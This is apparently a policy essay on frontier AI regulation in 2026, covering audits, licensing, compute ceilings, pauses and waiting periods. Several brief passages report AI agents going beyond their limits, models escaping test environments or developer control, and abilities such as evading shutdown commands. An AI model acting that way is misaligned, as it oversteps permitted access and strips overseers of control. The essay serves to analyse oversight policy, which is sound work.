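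China's experience complicates the claim that requiring approval would make a country lose the AI race. Since August 2023, companies there have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public. About 300 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, including some from young companies. This shows that a country can require permission and still have many competing developers. It doesn't show how long a proper review of dangerous abilities would take, because the Chinese authorities mainly look for forbidden content.

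OpenAI then moved partway back towards its earlier position. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company called for mandatory testing in June 2026 and was backing the FRONTIER Act by September. Under that bill, outside verifiers assess developers but do not approve releases. In just over three years, OpenAI had supported licences, opposed prior approval and then supported compulsory assessment, so it had not consistently favoured either more regulation or less.

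### Auditors without a veto

Outside audits have made more progress in law than licences have. In May 2026 the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for SB 315, which requires developers with revenues over $500 million to publish a safety framework and hire third-party auditors. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support and that lawmakers were seeking a de facto national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Illinois has since enacted safeguards for AI, as California and New York had already done.

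Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that audits were an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. But the revenue threshold exempts almost all such firms. His stronger objection was that each state's additions would undermine the common standard the companies wanted.

Illinois legislators heard testimony about a situation similar to the invented virus trial. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that favours regulation, told them that three leading developers had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. An audit would have given the state an independent opinion of those results, but it would not have required the companies to get outside consent before a release. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania said that people should see transparency, testing and auditing as "foundational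 safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability".

California has gone less far than Illinois, because SB 813 lets developers assess themselves instead of hiring a verifier. Illinois adds an auditor, but the auditor can't stop a launch.

Rubio-Licht reported in September 2026 that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay Hassabis published in July, proposing an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

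FINRA is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers, but its power comes from public law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees its rules. An AI body with the same legal backing would amount to a licensing authority, because a developer that lost its membership would have to stop operating. Without that backing, a developer that disliked a result could leave. Whether membership would be compulsory is therefore the most important question, and the comparison with FINRA doesn't settle it.

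Elon Musk suggested instead that developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient. But they gain from a competitor's delay, so a company might dispute every bad result as sabotage. They could also learn trade secrets during the tests.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find. This would give an auditor's report more force without making the auditor a regulator. Someone would still have to decide whether the company had fixed the problem before launch.

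### A suspension without a licensing law

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model without a licensing system. It used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive American technology, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

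Trump's order of 2 June did not authorise any licensing requirement, but under export law a company may need a government licence to give controlled technology to foreigners. Officials could therefore block access to a model, although Congress had never given them the power to block one on safety grounds. They also did not have to follow any procedure designed for judging AI models.

Representative Trahan complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press (2026). In arguing for legislation, developers can cite the episode as a reason to require clear criteria and a hearing, and safety advocates can cite it as proof that stopping a model for almost three weeks is practical.

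The Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at least 21 days before public release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the minimum fine for noncompliance at $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in about five minutes, so the minimum alone would not deter it.

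By September Warner had a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a safety board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's description includes no requirement that the board approve each model, so the bill requires review but not approval. The board might still be able to act against a model that failed to meet its standards.

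On 29 September, the day executives signed the accord at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent. This quick procedure fails if a single senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explained in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned Congress against legislating hastily.

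Cruz was working on his own bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner had told Reuters two weeks earlier that their bill was well-intentioned but focused on reporting incidents after they happened. He wanted Congress to act before an incident rather than work out a remedy afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

This comes closer to a nondecision than most of the episodes so far. Warner had a written proposal that the Senate could have adopted, and Cruz, a committee chairman with a rival bill, kept it from a vote. But Cruz objected in public and gave reasons, and many senators would refuse to pass a bill without debate before it had a number. Warner could still bring the bill back through the ordinary procedure. Nothing in the published accounts connects the objection to a company.

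### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with congressional offices. The bill turned a framework the company published in June into legislative language, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer regularly and have 72 hours to tell the department about any "imminent enumerated risk".

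According to Business Today's summary of Politico's report, the government could stop a model only to prevent a disaster that was both foreseeable and imminent, and that would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft barred every other federal agency and officer from halting a model's development, release or internal use.

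The disputed virus trial shows how much this differs from approval. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 10% chance that the model is as dangerous as the outside tester fears. An approval authority that wants to be 95% sure of safety would refuse consent. A judge who could block the release only if the danger were more likely than not would let it go ahead. The two procedures give opposite results for any probability between 5% and 50%. The percentages are illustrative, but words such as "imminent" would probably make the government's case even harder to prove.

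Critics focused on the burden of proof. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected many of their reactions. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, read the draft as requiring the department to show a judge in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would give the department's reasoning no deference and would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the bill would make it even harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model.

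Calvin was angriest that the draft combined this burden with limits on the states. In his reading, a state could no longer enforce a law or court order that suspended a model to protect its residents from an imminent catastrophe. This mattered because eight states were suing OpenAI to halt further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. If Calvin was right, the draft would have taken away state courts' power to block a model and given federal officials a similar power that they could rarely use.

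The damage threshold applies to the danger a model poses, so the government would not have to wait for the deaths or damage to occur. Anthropic also said that developers would have to report any model that broke out of its test environment and gained access to outside systems. Some criticism of the threshold therefore went too far. Mowshowitz, for example, argued that the attack on the AI company Hugging Face would not have triggered anything, because none of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 caused a billion dollars in damage. The better criticism is that officials might have only days, and limited access to the model, to prove from a small past incident that it could cause a large future harm.

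### Who pays the auditor

Much of the government's evidence would come from evaluators whom developers could pay directly. The draft required only that the payment not depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them.

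Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the draft did not require evaluators to have a government licence. He expected evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, and considered licensing the minimum needed to prevent this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, does require a licence, so Anthropic proposed less than the bill on this point.

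An experiment suggests the concern is realistic. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

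The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Unlike pollution auditors, many AI evaluators are researchers who would lose their reputations if a model they had cleared caused a disaster. Still, Congress could copy the Gujarat arrangement fairly cheaply by having developers pay into a fund and letting the Commerce Department assign the evaluators.

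### The company's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics on 18 October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his statement at length. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into a bill for offices that had asked what that would look like, and did not include everything the company wanted. The damage threshold came from California law. The draft improved on earlier rules by letting a court halt a model that a company was using only internally, a change Mowshowitz praised.

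On the role of judges, Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He compared the procedure to existing rules on urgent dangers at work. The comparison is fair on the judge's role, since the Labor Department must ask a federal court to intervene in those cases. Mowshowitz replied that such a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards.

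The June suspension makes Anthropic's preference for a judge easier to understand, because the company had just lost access to its own newest models under an order it considered unjustified. But the draft might not have prevented a repeat. The government had used export controls in June, and Cimino said the draft did not replace those or the government's other national security authorities.

Another possible explanation is the need to win votes in Congress. Cruz had asked for independent judges and a remedy for the patchwork of state laws, and the draft included both. Cimino said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. A company that wanted a law before the end of the year had to consider what Republicans would accept. The critics saw this as a reason to wait because they expected Democrats to gain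 seats in November and pass something stronger.

Anthropic's record on state laws also drew accusations of inconsistency. In June 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. He objected that the states would be unable to act while the federal government had no plan. The 2026 draft came with a federal plan, so he had not simply reversed his position. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, applied a tougher standard from Anthropic's own June framework, which would let Congress override state law only with rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the draft was weaker than that.

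David Sacks attacked the draft on opposite grounds, saying that a lower threshold for treating a system as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The June framework covered only developers of very large models who earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill kept those limits, few start-ups would have to comply. Critics had therefore made both accusations of capture against Anthropic over the same document, saying that it would burden small competitors and that it would protect a large company from the government.

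Cimino promised to make the wording on state laws more precise, look again at the damage threshold and propose ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, but he did not promise to let anyone outside a company refuse to approve a release.

Bullock was more sympathetic than most critics. He thought the draft was fairly reasonable, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and suggested that limiting the government's emergency powers might make sense if one did not trust the president to use them responsibly. A president who disliked a company could abuse those powers more easily than the rest of the bill. The same worry applies to licences and approvals, because an official with the power to refuse dangerous companies could use it against unpopular ones.

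## Compute limits and pauses

A ceiling on computing power would be harder to misuse than a licence, because officials would only have to count operations. A pause that ends on a fixed date would also leave them little discretion. Both measures would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. No government has yet imposed either on all its frontier developers.

### One number, two rules

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take about five months on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. Under a law with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, the company must document the run and can then go ahead. A ceiling of 10^26 would forbid the run, however safe the model would have been, and limit the company to a fifth of the computation it had planned.

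The American and European laws in this table all use thresholds. Only the draft treaty in the last row sets a ceiling.

| Text | Operations | Consequence for the run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| Biden's 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Developer had to report to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
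| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Much the same as in California |
| Draft treaty (November 2025) | 10^24 | The run is illegal |

These numbers count only the operations used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers can get better results from a model after training, for instance by having it attempt a problem many times. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24, with the rest of the computing power used when people run the model. Developers can also stay under a threshold by adapting a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

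Companies would have a much stronger reason to look for loopholes in a compute ceiling than in a compute threshold. Getting around a threshold lets a company avoid some paperwork, while getting around a ceiling would let it build a model as capable as the ones the law was meant to prevent.

A compute limit could cover all of a company's research instead of single training runs. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests restricting the computing power that companies use for AI research, perhaps to 10% of its level at the end of 2026 or even to zero. Regulators would then have to decide which work counts as research, which is harder than adding up the operations in one run.

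### A ceiling that inspectors could check

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the treaty in the table, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. By that estimate, the treaty would ban repeating a training run that OpenAI completed before 2023.

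To enforce the ceiling, governments would first have to find the chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which helps explain why the limit on undeclared clusters is so low. Governments would also use intelligence services to look for secret sites, and inspectors could demand access to suspected ones.

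A low ceiling is harder to verify than a high one. The five-month run in the example needs buildings that draw more than 100 megawatts, which satellites can spot. But 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's ceiling in about a month, and a government could hide them in an ordinary industrial building.

Software would offer little protection against a government that cheats. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while people use them. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use in production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. Inspectors would probably have to depend on controlling the chips.

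### Who can end a pause

A company can pause voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it moved the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company can resume when it is satisfied with its own progress.

A pause can also depend on a condition set in advance, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in testing before its safeguards are ready. The promise companies made in Seoul works this way, but each company judges for itself whether the condition has been met. If a regulator made that judgment instead, the same wording would bind companies much more tightly.

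When a government imposes a pause on all developers, a careful company no longer loses ground to its domestic rivals by stopping. Deciding when to end the pause is difficult. A fixed date is easy to enforce but may come before anyone has solved the problem that prompted the pause. A condition such as "until there are safety rules" avoids that, but a government friendly to industry could satisfy it in a month, and a divided one might never do so.

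### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They also asked for liability for harm caused by AI and for authorities that would track large pools of computing power. Several of the options missing from the codes had therefore been publicly proposed four months before the White House commitments.

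No government imposed a moratorium. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied that they shared some of the signatories' concerns and asked American and European leaders to hold a summit on AI. The companies kept training models, and in July Musk announced a new AI company.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good argument about safety research, but it doesn't address the signatories' other purpose of giving governments time to set up regulators.

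In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. No government adopted the ban.

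Calls for a slowdown then came from inside the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing more of its development work to its own models. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the report also called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before the report. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a pause "literally impossible" because Musk "would never slow down". That is a reasonable objection to a voluntary pause, but a pause required by law would not depend on Musk's willingness.

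Employees of AI companies published their own open letter in July. By September, Congress had still done little to restrain the industry, according to an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work in their offices with the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and a slower pace, and those countries' governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI later did the same.

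Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. That risk is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, and it may also explain why the codes contain no joint pause. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the American government to grant an exemption. Without one, a company's lawyers could object to a joint pause clause even if its managers wanted it.

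The official response was mixed. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The accord he signed a week later provided for outside auditors but not for a slowdown. On the third step, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

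Sanders and Casar presented their bill the day after Trump's speech. Their plan to pause advanced development has no end date. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and review procedures. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands. A company that broke the ban could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forced dissolution.

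The scope of the bill's permanent ban depends heavily on how the bill defines the banned systems. The summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The version that Common Dreams quoted would require a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". A prosecutor might persuade a court that some models already on sale meet the summary's broader test.

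Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Republican majority in Congress was unlikely to pass the bill, and even the Democratic majorities that take over in January may not be large enough to enact it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. On his figures, even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

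### Halts that companies chose

According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office said several companies had talked about pausing if their technology became too dangerous, but that none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". The strongest written commitment was Anthropic's promise to pause in its original Responsible Scaling Policy.

It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on regular risk reports, a published plan for safety work and the judgement of the company's leaders.

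The revised policy gives up the pause when no company has a clear lead, which is when competition is fiercest and managers are most tempted to cut corners. There is a case for the change. If one developer stops while several others continue, the public may be hardly any safer, and the one that stopped loses its influence over how the industry behaves.

The companies did halt some work later that year. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training of its latest models after more of its agents went beyond their limits, as AP reported. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's training, put off full internal use of another model, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the training delay. The delay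 freed staff for security work, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Research did not stop completely. Anthropic continued small-scale development, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The Bulgarian-language report *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted that both companies had kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic had brought out Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

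One commentator, in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened. Nobody else had seen the original date, and the company alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The commentator accepted that something had probably been delayed, because Anthropic had also reported a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

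Embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection if they saw the training schedule and were free to publish what they found. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace. But evaluators couldn't make the company keep to its schedule. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

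### A wait before building the successor

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a federal law. The government or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block the training, release or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws, and following the rules would not protect a careless company from liability. He endorsed, in outline, more of the missing options than any of the six codes includes, but he did not endorse a compute limit or a general pause.

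Amodei wanted regulators to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety had improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He proposed no figures, and a qualified agency would set the levels. This would restore something like the conditional pause Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also apply to the company's domestic competitors.

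His most specific proposal was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for work on safety. An agency could extend the wait. This was meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Earlier that month, researchers at METR, the non-profit whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

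A simple model shows what such a wait could achieve. Assume that a company can build each new model only with the help of the previous one. If the law requires a wait of w days and building then takes b days, the company can complete

365 ÷ (w + b)

generations a year. The building times below are invented.

| Wait | Building takes 90 days | Building takes 30 days | Building takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
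| None | 4.1 | 12.2 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Six months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The wait matters most if AI gets very good at building AI. A 90-day wait limits the company to about four generations a year, however fast the work becomes. But the company could keep working during the wait with its staff and older models, so the rule would slow it less than these figures suggest. Each generation could also be a bigger improvement than the last.

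Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment and may lengthen. As the table shows, that would still allow 15 generations a year if each took ten days to build. But the wait gives people two weeks to study a model before it starts work on its successor.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, considered even the proposed legal wait "too fast". Common Dreams (2026) quotes him saying that nothing in the essay would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table partly supports him, since a company that now produces two generations a year could nearly double its pace under a 90-day rule. Westover's stopgap is stricter because it would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

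Enforcement would also depend on difficult distinctions. Regulators would have to decide when a new model is "much more capable", and a company could describe a project as safety work even if the project also made its models smarter. Anthropic makes that distinction itself under its own 14-day rule.

Westover criticises a system in which a company must make a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Outside auditors review the argument, and development halts if they are not convinced. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Because there is so much pressure to continue, he expects auditors to accept weak arguments and companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

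Common Dreams presented this as a reply to Amodei, but Westover was writing about safety cases in general. His criticism still applies to Amodei's plan to let regulators judge models one at a time, and the pollution auditors in Gujarat show that inspectors can give companies the results they want. The criticism applies much less to the waiting period, which lasts a fixed time regardless of anyone's judgment of the model.

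Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the essay "very good" but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own October draft, which contained none of the proposals he liked in the essay. To test the company, he suggested that someone write the bill Amodei described and ask Anthropic to support it publicly. Casar replied that Congress should instead ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation had largely stalled but might move once Democrats controlled Congress.

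### The main objections

Competition from foreign rivals is the most common reason for opposing a pause. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies could well take the lead.

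Westover replies that the United States is several months ahead and that the lead is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American work. If so, slowing frontier development in the United States would slow China too. This argument supports a pause of a few months better than an indefinite one. Repeated waits could also use up the lead, since two 90-day waits a year add up to six months, though companies could do other work while they wait.

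The risk of theft weakens the case for building new models quickly. If a foreign government can steal the newest American model, as Wiblin and Westover both fear, building that model sooner also helps that government sooner. Anthropic used its delay partly to protect its models' weights, so a short pause might preserve more of the American lead than it gives up.

Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with Sanders is mostly about whether China would join and could be trusted. If he would not, he must justify continuing by his other reasons alone, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would recognise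 this.

Better algorithms create a problem specific to compute ceilings, because a fixed ceiling can gradually stop preventing the models it was meant to prevent. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 in a little over two years.

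Governments could lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. The draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient methods, but inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre. Amodei prefers to regulate capability directly, which avoids having to adjust a compute limit for better algorithms. However, an official can count the operations in a planned training run before it begins, while a capability threshold requires someone to predict or test what the model can do. If Westover is right that such tests are unreliable, a crude count may sometimes work better.

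A pause on training could also create a risk when it ended. If factories kept making chips during the pause, companies would then have far more of them and might jump to a much larger model than any they had tested. A ceiling on training compute that rose in small steps would reduce that risk, and so would limits on the chips themselves.

Delaying AI development could mean losing large benefits. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of people whom new treatments would have saved that year.

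People could still use existing models during a pause on training, so medicine would lose only what newer models would have added. A catastrophe could destroy the benefits permanently. People who think a year's delay would remove even a small chance of catastrophe will probably accept it, while those who think AI companies can handle the risks as they arise will see it as a year of avoidable deaths. Most Americans seem willing to accept some delay. In polling Wiblin cites, four in five wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

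## Whether industry influence explains the omissions

An option can be missing from a code because companies kept it out, because officials considered and rejected it, or because nobody proposed it. Three signs from the earlier discussion of nondecisions help separate these cases: an active demand for the option, a body that could have met that demand, and a traceable block. All three can be present even when companies did nothing, so blaming companies also requires evidence that they caused the block.

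### A verdict on each option

| Option | Live demand | Body that could have acted | Traceable block | Evidence that companies caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Brussels | Weak |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes | None known for the 2023 commitments | None |
| Independent approval | Yes | Yes in Washington, but not the EU code's drafters | Yes, in Trump's June 2026 order | Unclear |
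| Compute limit | Yes, from a few people | Yes, but no known request | None known | None |
| Pause | Yes | Yes | Yes, an open refusal | Points both ways |

Officials mostly rejected new liability rules openly, so this was an ordinary decision. The withdrawal of the European directive comes closest to a nondecision, though companies were only one of several groups that welcomed it. The omission from the codes also matters less here, since ordinary tort law applies anyway.

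The omission of licensing from the 2023 White House commitments may be a nondecision. Altman and Microsoft had publicly asked for licensing two months before the commitments were published, and officials could have named it as a task for Congress. The public record does not show whether anyone raised it in the talks. If companies kept it out, they did so against the public position of two signatories. A negotiator's notes could show whether that happened.

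Independent approval is the clearest nondecision of the five. Trump's June 2026 order set up voluntary testing and withheld authority for any compulsory licensing or preclearance. The officials who then wrote the testing framework could not use the order to give themselves a veto, even if they all wanted one. This fits Bachrach and Baratz's later definition of a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a challenge. It is harder to say who was responsible. Some companies had wanted a shorter review, but OpenAI called for compulsory testing that same month. Trump also had his own worries about China, so companies may have welcomed the clause without causing it.

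The omission of a compute limit lacks the third sign of industry influence, a traceable block. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap on training compute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its draft treaty two years later. Both demands were specific, but they came from a handful of researchers and campaigners, and no government is known to have proposed a cap while negotiating any of the six codes. Like Springdale's school administrators, supporters may have kept quiet because they thought asking was hopeless, but only interviews could establish that.

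Governments have more often rejected a pause than avoided the subject. Members of the European Parliament answered the 2023 open letter by asking for a summit, and later codes included halts that companies control. Trump rejected a slowdown at the United Nations a week before he signed the accord. Amodei had just asked for a slower pace, so the most visible evidence about companies suggests that their influence does not explain the refusal. Other executives may have opposed a slowdown in private.

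### What a voluntary text can contain

A voluntary code cannot set up a court or a licensing office. If that explained the omissions, the same governments' binding laws should include the missing options. The EU's AI Act partly fits this explanation, because it lets the Commission take a model off the market, a power no code could create. But California and New York require neither a licence nor outside approval, although a statute could require both.

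Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, checked this more widely. They examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and recorded the rules that each one lacked as well as those it had. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, so the form of the text explains a good deal. Yet outside the EU, no jurisdiction had used binding law to make a model developer evaluate its models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. (The study is a working draft, with data up to 30 July 2026.)

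These governments have an extra difficulty because the companies they would like to license are based elsewhere. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think such governments could still make market access conditional on compulsory testing and independent audits. This requirement would work much like a licence.

Critics of the industry can also reply that someone chose to make the text voluntary, which ruled out every option that needs a statute. This argument is convincing when the text takes the place of a law. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that the executives who met Trump in September agreed to voluntary measures "in lieu of new federal rules".

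The reply fails when a code runs alongside legislation. In Europe, legislators had chosen the policy instruments before anyone drafted the code, and companies that sign it are still subject to the Commission's powers. The reply also fails if the participants had no binding alternative, though the G7 governments, for example, could have opened talks on a treaty. The White House commitments of 2023 are an intermediate case, because officials promised binding rules but Congress never passed them.

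### The fear of falling behind

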